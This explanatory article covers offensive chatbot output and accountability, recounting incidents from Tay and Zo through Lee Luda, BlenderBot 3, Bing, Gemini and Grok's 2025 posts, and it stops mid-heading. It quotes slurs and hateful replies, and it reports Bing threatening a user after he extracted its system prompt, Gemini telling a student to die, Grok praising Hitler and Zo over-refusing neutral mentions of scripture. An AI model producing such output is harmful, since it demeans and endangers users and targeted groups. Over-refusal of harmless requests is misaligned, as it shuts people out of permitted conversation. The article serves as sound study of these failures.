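# Offensive output from chatbots: incidents, moderation and accountability

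## What offensive chatbot output is and who shapes it

A chatbot is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Most chatbots now run on a language model, a system trained on a very large body of text to produce the likely next words of a conversation. Some chatbot replies are offensive. In 2017, when someone asked Microsoft's chatbot Zo what it thought about healthcare, it replied, "The far majority practise it peacefully but the quaran is very violent" (quoted in The Intercept, 2025). Microsoft called such replies rare.

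The person who typed the question is the user, and the question is the prompt. Microsoft had two roles. It was the developer, the company that trains the language model, and the operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public. Often these are separate firms: a shop that puts a customer-service chatbot on its website usually pays a developer such as OpenAI for the use of a model. (Confusingly, OpenAI's own rules use "developer" for the shop, which is an operator in the sense just given.)

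Offensive output means text or images from a chatbot that demean, abuse, sexualise or falsely accuse people, whether or not the output is illegal. Examples include racial slurs, insults to the user, fake nude pictures of real women and invented criminal records. For *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, Tangermann and Christian (2026) typed "I'm alone with an African" into Google's search engine. AI Overviews, the feature that puts a generated answer above the search results, displayed advice to "call emergency services" or "leave the area" if they felt unsafe. They got similar advice about being alone with an Indian. The answer contained no slur and included a caveat that another person's company is a concern only to someone who feels threatened, but it was still offensive because it treated a person's origin as a reason to give emergency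 advice.

Hate speech is a narrower term, for expression that attacks people for a group trait such as religion, ethnicity or sex. Its legal definition varies by country. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a working definition that covers any communication that attacks people, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. This is broader than what international human rights law forbids, which is incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. That law has no universal definition of hate speech. The UN definition also excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. Zo's reply is a borderline case under this definition, since it criticises a scripture and calls most believers peaceful. Many Muslims would still take it as an unprovoked insult.

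### Offensive, false or unlawful

Arguments about a reply like Zo's tend to confuse three questions: whether it is offensive, whether it is false, and whether it is unlawful. The answers often differ. Google's advice about Africans is demeaning, but it is hard to find a false sentence in it or name a law it breaks. A chatbot that gets the current year wrong has said something false but not offensive.

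Whether offensive output is legal also depends on the country. In 2016 Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot, posted that the Holocaust was "made up". That claim is false and offensive everywhere, but asserting it is a crime in Germany and generally lawful in the United States. Falsity matters little for sexual images, because a fake nude can be unlawful even when every viewer knows it is fake. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, notes that sharing an intimate image of someone without their consent is an offence in the UK whether or not AI made it, and that from 6 February 2026 it is also an offence to create such an image or ask for one.

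Defamation is a false statement of fact, communicated to someone else, that harms a person's reputation. Its tone is irrelevant. A polite but false claim that a named accountant went to prison for fraud can be defamatory, while abuse that asserts no fact usually is not. Unlike hate speech, defamation does not have to involve a group trait. Details such as the degree of fault a claimant must prove vary by country.

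The United Nations' *Hate Speech, Mis- and Disinformation* also distinguishes information that is merely wrong from disinformation, which is intended to deceive. This distinction is hard to apply to generated text. A person may use a chatbot to deceive, but when a model invents a criminal conviction unprompted, no one may have intended to deceive.

These distinctions matter in practice because a filter that looks for slurs will miss the polite sentence about the accountant, and better fact-checking would not have changed Google's safety advice.

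### How a reply takes shape

**General training.** The developer first trains the model to predict what comes next in text such as web pages, books and forum threads. People write a lot of abuse, so the model learns to predict that too. The developer chooses the text and can remove some of the worst. The people who wrote the text have no control over how the developer uses it.

**Safety training.** After the general stage, the developer trains the model further to decline or soften harmful replies. This requires deciding which replies are harmful, and some developers publish their decisions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule a level of authority. The ban on hateful content about protected groups (race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability and so on) has the highest level, so neither an operator nor a user can lift it. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals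 has a lower level, and a user can lift it by asking, so the model should comply when a short, balding professor asks to be roasted. OpenAI illustrates the boundary with two advertisements for a flatmate in Brooklyn. The model should write the one that says "no parents" but omit the exclusion from the one that says "no white people".

Whether a hateful phrase breaks a developer's rules also depends on context. OpenAI allows a model to quote a line of antisemitic propaganda to explain why it is harmful, if the reply clearly marks it as propaganda. It also allows a model to translate or classify offensive text that the user has pasted in, because the user already has it.

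OpenAI concedes that its products do not fully follow its rules, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons. Training can lag behind a change in the rules. It can accidentally teach the opposite of what a rule requires. It cannot cover every situation that arises once millions of people use a product. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly when the setting changes.

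The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the operator gives the model before any user's message. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told 404 Media that operators secretly add these instructions to what the user types. Microsoft's instructions for Sydney, a chatbot it released in 2023, included one to "respectfully decline" jokes that "can hurt a group of people". Riedl warned that models can behave unpredictably when such instructions conflict with others from the operator or the user. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Elon Musk's company xAI attributed its chatbot Grok's posts praising Hitler in July 2025 to three lines of instruction. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, so a chatbot's behavior may worsen from one week to the next.

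**Retrieved material.** Many chatbots look things up before they answer. AI Overviews draws on web pages, and Grok draws on the surrounding posts when someone addresses it on X, Musk's social network. The operator chooses these sources, but strangers write the content. OpenAI's rules give no authority to retrieved or quoted text, so the model should ignore any commands hidden in a web page unless someone with authority has told it to follow them. This helps protect against hijacking, but does less to stop a bigoted page that contains no commands from influencing the answer.

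The user's message also shapes the output, and users sometimes want it to be offensive. TechRadar's *Elon Musk’s Grok sparks outrage with vulgar posts about religion* describes users who found a style of prompt that made Grok produce vulgar posts about religious groups and football disasters. By contrast, the user who received an offensive reply from Zo had only asked about healthcare. Earlier turns of a conversation can matter as much as the last one, and OpenAI lets paying customers include "assistant" messages that the model did not generate.

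A **moderation filter** is a separate program that scores a prompt or a reply and can block it. The operator normally decides whether to run one and how strict to make it. A stricter filter blocks more abuse but also produces more false positives, which are harmless texts marked as offensive. The model itself can make a similar error, called over-refusal, when it declines a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. After Grok's July 2025 posts, xAI said that it would block hate speech before Grok could publish it, though The Decoder noted that the company did not explain how. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, doubts that engineering alone is enough. In NYU's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, she calls for policies and substantial human oversight alongside the technical measures.

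An outsider can usually see only the prompt and the reply. OpenAI tells its models to keep the full text of system prompts private by default, and few developers describe their training text in detail. Someone who receives an insult therefore cannot tell whether it came from an old forum thread, a careless instruction or a web page that the chatbot had just read. The company can often find out, but it is mostly free to decide whether to publish the answer.

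### Who may have to answer

Each stage can be traced to someone. The developer chose the training text and trained the model to stay within limits. The operator wrote the system prompt, connected the model to the web and decided on the filter. The user typed the message. Two more parties are involved when the text spreads beyond the chat window. The hosting platform is the service where the text appears, such as X for Grok's posts. A republisher is anyone who passes the text on, such as a newspaper that prints it or a person who posts a screenshot. Under the traditional common-law rule, someone who repeats a defamatory accusation can be liable along with the person who first made it, though some countries have relaxed that rule for online material.

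One company can fill several of these roles, and one episode can lead to legal action against several parties. On the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) followed the aftermath of Grok's sexualised images of real people, including children. People sued xAI over the images, and police arrested some users for producing sexual images of children with Grok. In July 2026 Masnick reported that xAI had itself sued a user. In each dispute, the accused party can say with some truth that the image would not exist without someone else, because making it took both a user's request and a model that complied.

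Control over a stage does not settle who is liable, because the law may exempt people on other grounds. Many countries have some form of intermediary immunity, a rule that shields a service from liability for content that others supply. The rule was written for content posted by people, and it fits a chatbot's reply badly because the company's own system produces the words in response to a user's request. Philosophers also worry about a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. The user may not have wanted a chatbot's insult, and nobody at the developer or the operator may have foreseen it.

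### Public replies and private chats

The same sentence can do different damage depending on where it appears. An insult in a private chat reaches one reader, who can close the window, while an insult on a social network reaches everyone who follows the thread, including the people it is about, and can keep spreading after the operator deletes it. Defamation requires a false accusation to reach someone other than its target. A private chat meets this requirement if the user asks about a neighbour, but not if users ask about themselves and don't share the answer.

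Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to protect all users from illegal content and children from harmful content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, 2026). It covers services on which users share material with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), harmful AI-generated material in a social media post falls under the same rules as a human's post. The act does not cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, does not search several websites or databases, and cannot generate pornography.

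Grok's image generator fell under two sets of duties, depending on whether the images appeared on a social network or only on the user's screen. In January 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into X over sexual deepfakes (faked images of real people) that users had created and shared through the Grok account there. In February it said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, where a user deals with the chatbot alone. It was still considering whether xAI had broken a separate rule on age checks for pornography.

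DW reported that Keir Starmer, then prime minister, called this a loophole and promised to close it. A statute of April 2026 is meant to bring chatbots under the rules on illegal content, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). But the duty towards adults covers only illegal content, so an answer like Google's, which was demeaning but apparently lawful, would fall outside it however many adults saw it.

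### The evidence and its weak points

Public replies also leave more traces, so incident records lean towards chatbots that post in the open. These records often rest on screenshots, as PolitiFact's account of Grok's deleted posts does, and they cannot show how often a chatbot produces offensive output, because nobody counts the harmless replies. Audits allow a count, because outsiders put a fixed set of prompts to a chatbot or sample its output, then grade the results. In one audit, the Anti-Defamation League found every chatbot it tested worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. But an audit's result depends on the prompts and the graders, and it becomes outdated as soon as the operator changes the product. Experiments on models can isolate a cause, though often in a model or setting unlike the one the public uses. Tests of moderation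 filters treat human labels as correct, although people disagree about what is offensive. A court ruling binds one jurisdiction and depends on the facts of one case, while regulators can act only within their statutes and may take months to reach a finding. Studies of blame record what people say about a described case. Those answers may not match what people would do after a real one, and they cannot establish who deserves the blame. Philosophical and legal arguments address that question, but their conclusions depend on premises that no experiment can check.

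## Recorded incidents from Tay to Gemini, 2016 to 2024

Reporters have covered chatbot failures closely since Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later. They have usually had only the chatbot's words and a company statement to work from, unless the company later published more or a regulator investigated.

### Tay and Zo

Microsoft designed Tay to imitate the tone of a 19-year-old American woman and to learn from the people who talked to it. *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described it as an experiment in real-time machine learning. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets before Microsoft suspended the account. The tweets included the Holocaust denial already mentioned and a jibe that Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender celebrity, "isn't a real woman".

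Users produced many of the worst tweets by writing "repeat after me" followed by something vile, which Tay then posted. This required only copying, not learning, and it is still not publicly known whether Microsoft built the function in or Tay picked it up from users. In the case of the Holocaust tweet, however, a user asked only whether the Holocaust had happened, and Tay supplied the denial. The denial might have come from the original training text or from things other users had said that day.

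Microsoft apologised on 25 March in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The company said it had built a lot of filtering into Tay and stress-tested it before release, but "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" had exploited a vulnerability. It took full responsibility for failing to foresee this. In *Tay*, Lee noted for the BBC that Microsoft did not explain what the vulnerability was.

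Some of the filtering was visible to users. When they mentioned Eric Garner, a Black man killed by New York police in 2014, Tay gave safe, canned answers. A list of blocked topics covers only what someone thought to include, and it is a weak defence against users who can dictate whole sentences for the chatbot to repeat. Xiaoice, a similar chatbot that Microsoft had run in China since 2014, apparently without a major incident, may also have reassured the company.

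Microsoft responded by deleting the tweets and taking Tay offline. On 30 March it accidentally put Tay back online during testing. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck repeating "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second, and Microsoft withdrew it again. Tay has never returned. Researchers later used the case to study whom the public blames for a chatbot's words.

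Microsoft released Zo, Tay's successor, in December 2016, starting with the messaging app Kik. Zo's 2017 remark about the Quran shows that offensive replies still got through. By July 2018 Zo was also refusing harmless messages. Chloe Rose Stuart-Ulin reported in Quartz that it would not engage with any mention of the Middle East, the Quran or the Torah, even a neutral one, but would discuss Christianity. Such over-refusal can itself be offensive, because it shut out Muslim and Jewish users who mentioned their own scripture while Christians could discuss their religion. Microsoft retired Zo in stages during 2019.

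### Lee Luda

The South Korean company Scatter Lab launched Lee Luda (also spelled Iruda) on Facebook Messenger in December 2020. The chatbot had the persona of a 20-year-old student and attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. According to The Next Web's *Chatbot shut down after saying it ‘really hates lesbians’* (2021), Luda called lesbians "disgusting", used a racial slur for Black people and, when asked about trans people, answered "Yuck, I really hate them". Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021. The company apologised and compared Luda to a child that still had a lot to learn.

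That comparison is misleading about how Luda worked. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises the findings of the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. Scatter Lab had trained its model on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, a popular messaging app. It then added 100 million messages from women in their twenties to a database of replies. Luda answered by selecting one of these messages, rather than composing a reply word by word as most chatbots now do.

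The "Yuck" reply was probably typed by a real woman, but she may have been writing about mushrooms. The model turned her words into hate speech by matching them to a question about trans people. A moderation filter that checked each message in the database separately could easily have passed hers, because it was offensive only as a reply to that question.

Scatter Lab had obtained the messages through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. The apps' login terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the commission found that this was not explicit consent, since users could not have guessed that their private chats would be used for a chatbot. The commission also found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses before training. The company had posted 1,431 messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, with 22 first names and 34 locations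 still in them.

In April 2021 the commission fined Scatter Lab 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the privacy law. The fine came to roughly 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose messages the company had used.

Scatter Lab had described its data very differently, maintaining in Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the database held only separate, de-identified sentences and that its model had learned from de-identified data. It still planned to scrap both the database and the model.

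Users also sued Scatter Lab. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025 that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. The court rejected the company's arguments that it had disguised people's identities well enough and that training a chatbot counted as scientific research. Lee (2025), in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*, reported that the awards were 100,000 to 400,000 won per user (about $73 to $290) and that Scatter Lab had appealed.

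Scatter Lab's chatbot Luda became notorious for hate speech, but the company faced a penalty and a damages award for breaking privacy law. Both proceedings concerned the people whose messages the company used to build Luda, and neither provided a remedy for the groups the chatbot insulted.

### BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website on 5 August 2022, open only to adults in the United States. *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* (Meyer, 2022) recounts that within days the chatbot had repeated antisemitic tropes and denied that Donald Trump lost the 2020 election. It also claimed that American rabbis had advocated a "final solution" in 1940.

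Meta had warned at launch that the chatbot could make rude or offensive comments, and it kept the demonstration running. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, called the replies painful but argued that public demonstrations were important for building robust systems. Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations it could use for improvements. Meyer thought this "fair enough", and noted how much attitudes had changed since Microsoft hurriedly withdrew Tay.

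The defence depends on whether the company learns something and whether the people insulted are the ones who benefit. Meta published enough for others to judge whether it learned something.

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot produced a reply. The model first determined whether to search the web and whether to consult its stored notes on the conversation. If it searched, it selected a passage from the results. It then wrote a reply using that passage, any relevant note and the conversation so far. Meta had trained the selection step to copy words directly from web pages, which reduces invention but can bring whatever the pages contain into the reply. The general training text also included a large collection of Reddit discussions. An antisemitic trope could have come from the web pages, the training text or the user's own messages. In her statement,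 Pineau did not trace the offensive replies to any one of these sources.

Shuster and colleagues stated that the model "is not updated online", meaning that it did not change while people were talking to it. Meta retrained it in large batches, using collected conversations. Users could steer a single conversation, but they could not have taught the model antisemitism over its first weekend, as many people believe Tay's users did.

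Meta later measured the problem in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which analysed 227,637 conversations from the first 15 weeks, all from users who had agreed to share them. The researchers called a conversation adversarial if Meta's safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, a threshold they admitted was fairly arbitrary. Three paid workers graded each message in a sample. They judged 0.6% of the chatbot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones.

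Those percentages are per reply. The chatbot sent about 2.8 million replies in these conversations, so at the overall rate of 1.1%, around 30,000 were inappropriate. A standard conversation contained about 12 replies from the chatbot. If the inappropriate replies were spread evenly, about one standard conversation in fifteen contained one.

Users' complaints would have been a poor substitute for this grading, because users marked only 2,272 replies as inappropriate and the paid workers thought nearly half of those were good.

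To repair the model, Xu and colleagues trained a new version, BlenderBot 3x, to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. The workers rated 94.4% of its replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, though "good" here also means sensible and on topic. The new version also gave safer replies in challenging situations. This evidence supports Pineau's argument reasonably well, since the public conversations did help to produce a better model. It does not show that an open demonstration was necessary, because a smaller trial with warned volunteers might have supplied much of the same data.

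### Bing's hostile conversations

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to people on a waiting list. *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien's article for the Associated Press, describes a long conversation in which the chatbot denied its past mistakes and then became hostile to the reporter. It compared the reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, mocked the reporter's height, face and teeth, and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The murder claim could have been defamatory if the chatbot had made it to someone else.

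Ordinary questions could also lead to hostile replies. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduced a conversation that began when a user asked where the new Avatar film was showing. The chatbot insisted that the year was still 2022 and the film was not out yet. When the user disagreed, it called them "unreasonable and stubborn" and told them, "You have not been a good user." Willison thought the screenshots were probably real because they fitted other users' examples and the person's posting history looked genuine.

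In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft said the problem occurred in sessions of 15 or more questions. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Microsoft called the result "a style we didn't intend" and said most readers would not run into it.

The account is plausible, if incomplete. A chatbot's replies are shaped by earlier turns, including its own, so one argumentative reply makes another more likely, and a user who argues back adds to the effect.

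Microsoft announced the fix in a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*. It capped chats at 5 exchanges per session and 50 per day. After the fifth exchange, the user had to start a new topic, which cleared the earlier text. The cap had little effect on most users, since Microsoft's data showed that the vast majority found their answers within five exchanges.

But long sessions do not explain every incident. O'Brien got defensive replies after "just a handful of questions" about the chatbot's past mistakes. Willison's post includes a clearer example. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had tricked the chatbot into revealing its system prompt by posing as an OpenAI developer. He later gave it his name and asked for its honest opinion of him. It searched the web, found his tweets about the leak, called him a potential threat and wrote, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".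 The reply opens with "Hello, this is Bing", an introduction the chatbot was allowed to use only at the start of a conversation, according to the leaked system prompt. This was therefore very probably the first reply of the session, and a cap on session length would not have prevented it.

Willison, who had no access to the training records, suspected that Microsoft had trained its chatbot differently from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT using people's judgments of which replies were best, and ChatGPT had been public since November without producing anything like this range of strange replies. Willison thought Microsoft might have relied instead on written instructions, including one to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who also had no access to the records, went further, telling the Associated Press it was "utterly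 bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails OpenAI had built, and "disingenuous" to treat the failures as a matter of tone.

Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a longer account published in April, described the company's preparation. Testers had tried to provoke harmful replies from the underlying model since late summer 2022, and another team had attacked the finished chatbot in "numerous rounds" before the preview. Microsoft had also added moderation filters for both prompts and replies. Reporters had seen what looked like one of these filters at work. O'Brien, for example, watched the chatbot display a toxic answer, erase it within seconds and offer a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot.

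The April account still attributed the off-tone replies to very long sessions and did not address those in shorter sessions. If the testing was as thorough as Microsoft described, either the testers missed behavior that the public found within days, or they found it and Microsoft released the chatbot anyway, but the document does not show which.

### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024 Vidhay Reddy, a graduate student in Michigan, was using Google's chatbot Gemini for coursework about the problems of ageing adults. After a series of ordinary questions, Gemini replied, "You are not special, you are not important, and you are not needed." The message also called him a burden on society and ended by asking him to die. Reddy told CBS News that it had scared him for more than a day. His sister, who was with him, worried about what such a message might do to someone already thinking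 of self-harm.

Google responded that language models sometimes give nonsensical answers, that this answer had broken its policies and that it had acted to prevent similar ones. It did not say what it had changed. "Nonsensical" is an odd word for a fluent message with a consistent theme, and it does not explain what caused the reply.

Reddy had shared the conversation through a public Google link, so readers did not have to rely on a screenshot. The earlier prompts were mostly pasted exam and homework questions and contained no insults or requests for abuse. The cause of the reply remains unknown. Some of the questions dealt with the abuse of elderly people, and the conversation was fairly long. Either could have made a cruel reply slightly more likely, but plenty of students must have had long conversations on grim subjects without being told to die.

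### Which explanations hold up

Companies and the press have often blamed users for these failures. Tay is the strongest case for this, but the evidence is mixed, because repeating a sentence on request is different from learning to produce similar ones, and Microsoft never published a breakdown of the 96,000 tweets. Users provoked some of Bing's hostile replies, but the user who asked about a film had only corrected a date.

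BlenderBot 3 is the only case with numbers. Its replies were about four times as likely to be inappropriate in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, so provocation mattered, or at least went together with bad replies. But most conversations were standard, and combining the two rates with the number of replies in each group shows that nearly two in five of the inappropriate replies came in standard conversations. Blocking every hostile user would not have prevented those. The graders also found 23% of the human messages in adversarial conversations inappropriate, a far higher rate than for the chatbot's replies.

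Training data contributed to several of the incidents in different ways. Luda replied with whole messages that people had written in the past, while BlenderBot 3 and Bing generated new sentences from patterns in their training text and from pages they had just retrieved. Removing an offensive sentence from Luda's database would have stopped Luda from sending it, but deleting one from a language model's training text might not prevent similar output, because the model can generate an equivalent sentence from other material.

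Outsiders can check very few of the companies' accounts. Meta's is the most open because it released the model, the code and a large set of conversations, so other researchers can repeat the grading or look for causes that Meta overlooked. A regulator with the power to investigate found that Scatter Lab's claim about de-identified data was wrong. Outsiders can partly test Microsoft's explanation for Bing against published conversations, which show that length was not the only cause. But they did not know for certain which model they were talking to. O'Brien reported that it was GPT-3.5, Willison passed on a rumour that it was GPT-4, and Microsoft said in its April account that it was GPT-4. Outsiders cannot test the explanations that Tay had a "vulnerability" or that Gemini's answer was "nonsensical".

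### What incident databases can count

Two public collections record such cases. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports of the same event under a numbered incident. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated incident monitor. The monitor gathers news articles, uses AI to identify those that describe harm or a risk of harm from AI, and groups the ones that seem to concern the same event.

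Both are useful for finding out what happened and when, and for checking whether a supposedly new failure has happened before. The AI Incident Database also keeps copies of reports, which helps when a company has deleted the original posts, as Microsoft did with Tay's. Its Tay entry includes Microsoft's apology alongside the press coverage.

The number of reports in an entry reflects how much attention the incident received. Tay's entry has 28. Lee Luda's has 13, including The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021). Yet Luda ran for weeks, compared with hours for Tay, reached hundreds of thousands of people and led to a government penalty. The gap in reports probably reflects Microsoft's fame and the English-language press more than the harm done.

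Counting incidents instead of reports does not solve the problem, because an incident has no fixed size. Gemini's single message to one student counts as one incident, and so does the launch of BlenderBot 3, with its roughly 30,000 inappropriate replies. Insults in private chats enter the record only if the user saves them and a journalist or a contributor takes an interest.

The counts are not rates either. Tay's total number of tweets is known, but the number of offensive ones is not. For BlenderBot 3, Meta published the total and graded a sample, which gives a rate of 1.1%. If the OECD's monthly count doubled, chatbots might have become more abusive, or the same chatbots might have gained more users and more press coverage.

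## Grok's repeated failures, 2025 and 2026

xAI released Grok in November 2023 and advertised its "rebellious streak". Between May 2025 and August 2026 the chatbot went through at least eight separate bouts of offensive output. xAI explained some of them publicly and, after the first, began to publish Grok's system prompts. Outsiders can therefore compare the company's explanations with each other and with what users saw, which they could barely do for Tay or Gemini.

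Most of the offensive output appeared in Grok's public replies on X, which draw on the surrounding posts. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that xAI had also trained Grok partly on posts from X, where conspiracy theories are common.

### An unapproved change in May 2025

In February 2025, users found a line in Grok's system prompt that told the chatbot to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He said that Musk had not been involved and that xAI had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2025) that the system was "working as it should". The episode showed that one employee could change Grok's answers for all users, although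 this change did not make them offensive.

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, cartoons, taxes and a picture of a dog. The term refers to a false claim that someone is organising the mass killing of white farmers there. In some replies it called the claim disputed and mentioned that South African courts had rejected it. When users complained that the answers were off topic, Grok apologised and then often returned to the subject.

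xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt in the early hours of that day, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admitted that the change had bypassed its existing review process. It promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, tighten the review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

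The operator's prompt caused these replies, as xAI accepted, and users clearly did not provoke them. But xAI did not publish the altered text or name the person who wrote it, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI did not say what had happened to the staff involved. Musk had repeatedly promoted the "white genocide" claim himself, which made people suspicious, but nothing xAI published shows who wanted the change or why.

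The second failure of that week is harder to explain. Asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed, Grok answered about six million, then said it was "skeptical" of the figure because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". The Independent's *Elon Musk’s AI chatbot blames ‘programming error’ for Holocaust denial* reported that the chatbot later attributed this to a "programming error". A chatbot's explanation of its own output is weak evidence because the model generates it like any other reply, usually without access to the company's records.

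The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that the altered prompt might have told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general, and that this distrust then spread to the Holocaust. This explanation would fit, but the only known text of the altered prompt came from Grok itself. The Decoder also noted that xAI had not said whether the two failures were connected. The dates do not settle the question either, since The Decoder placed the Holocaust reply on 15 May, by which time Grok seemed to have stopped talking about South Africa.

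Publishing the prompts helped only partly. The Decoder reported that in tests in April, Grok had stopped naming Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed. Further training or some other control could have caused this, and neither would appear on GitHub. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about those controls too.

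### The Hitler posts of July 2025

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". He asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that second-hand smoke does not exist and that Covid-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is not publicly known whether xAI trained on any of the replies.

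Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". That weekend the company added two instructions to the published prompt. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were "well substantiated", according to the text The Decoder took from GitHub.

xAI later traced the failure to a different set of instructions. By its account, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length, an update to code outside the language model went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update accidentally brought back old instructions that xAI had stopped using. Three lines did the damage:

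- Grok was to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It was to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It was to reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating information already in the post.

The model receives these lines together with the thread it is answering. If the thread contains a sneer about Jewish surnames, an instruction to reflect the thread's tone makes the sneer a pattern for the reply. xAI said the lines made Grok follow earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have answered responsibly or refused. It said they also led Grok to "ignore its core values" to make its answer engaging. The ban on repetition probably made things worse, because it ruled out a bland summary of the thread. Each reply also became part of the thread and could influence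 the next, as in Bing's hostile conversations.

The best-known thread began with an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, which had mocked children who died in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas. Grok linked the surname to "extreme leftist activism" and added "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use to blame Jews for whatever has gone wrong. It also misidentified a woman in an unrelated photo as Steinberg, although her name tag showed a different name. When a user asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with the problem, Grok answered Hitler. Another user asked why, and it described rounding people up and putting them in camps as "effective".

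Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in an old video game. According to TheWrap's *X User Threatens to Sue Elon Musk*, it gave a user a plan for breaking into the home of Will Stancil, a political commentator, and sexually assaulting him. Rosen, Lankford and other members of the US Congress (2025) wrote in *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

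### Sixteen hours

xAI said that the update was live for 16 hours. Counting from 11 p.m., that ends at about 3 p.m. on 8 July in California, or 6 p.m. on the east coast. The times match what people saw on X, because it was around 6 p.m. eastern time that Grok's account called the posts "an unacceptable error".

It was night in California for about half of those hours. xAI said that it noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and started investigating immediately. Staff then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to find out which part caused the replies. This was a sensible way to find the three lines, but it doesn't explain why the account kept posting in the meantime, because xAI could have switched it off without knowing the cause.

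The company also did not mention the monitoring team it had promised in May. The right fix would depend on whether the team did not exist yet, missed the posts overnight, or saw them but had no authority to stop the bot.

That evening, Grok's account announced that xAI was removing the posts and would screen for hate speech before Grok published anything. Grok stopped replying publicly in text and posted only images, then stopped posting images too, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI froze only the public account, and users could still talk to Grok in a private tab, Gold reported for CNN in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*. The same night xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the published prompt, and on 9 July it launched a new model, Grok 4, as planned.

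xAI issued its full apology on 12 July, when it turned the account back on. It said it had removed the old code and restructured "the entire system to prevent further abuse", and it promised to publish the new prompt.

The New York Times later found that xAI had put the "politically incorrect" line back on 15 July, only a week after removing it in an emergency. The company may have decided that its investigation had cleared the line.

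When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI responded by telling the model to base its answers on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". The instruction mentioned Musk because Grok 4 had also sometimes looked up his opinions before answering controversial questions.

### Musk's explanation and xAI's

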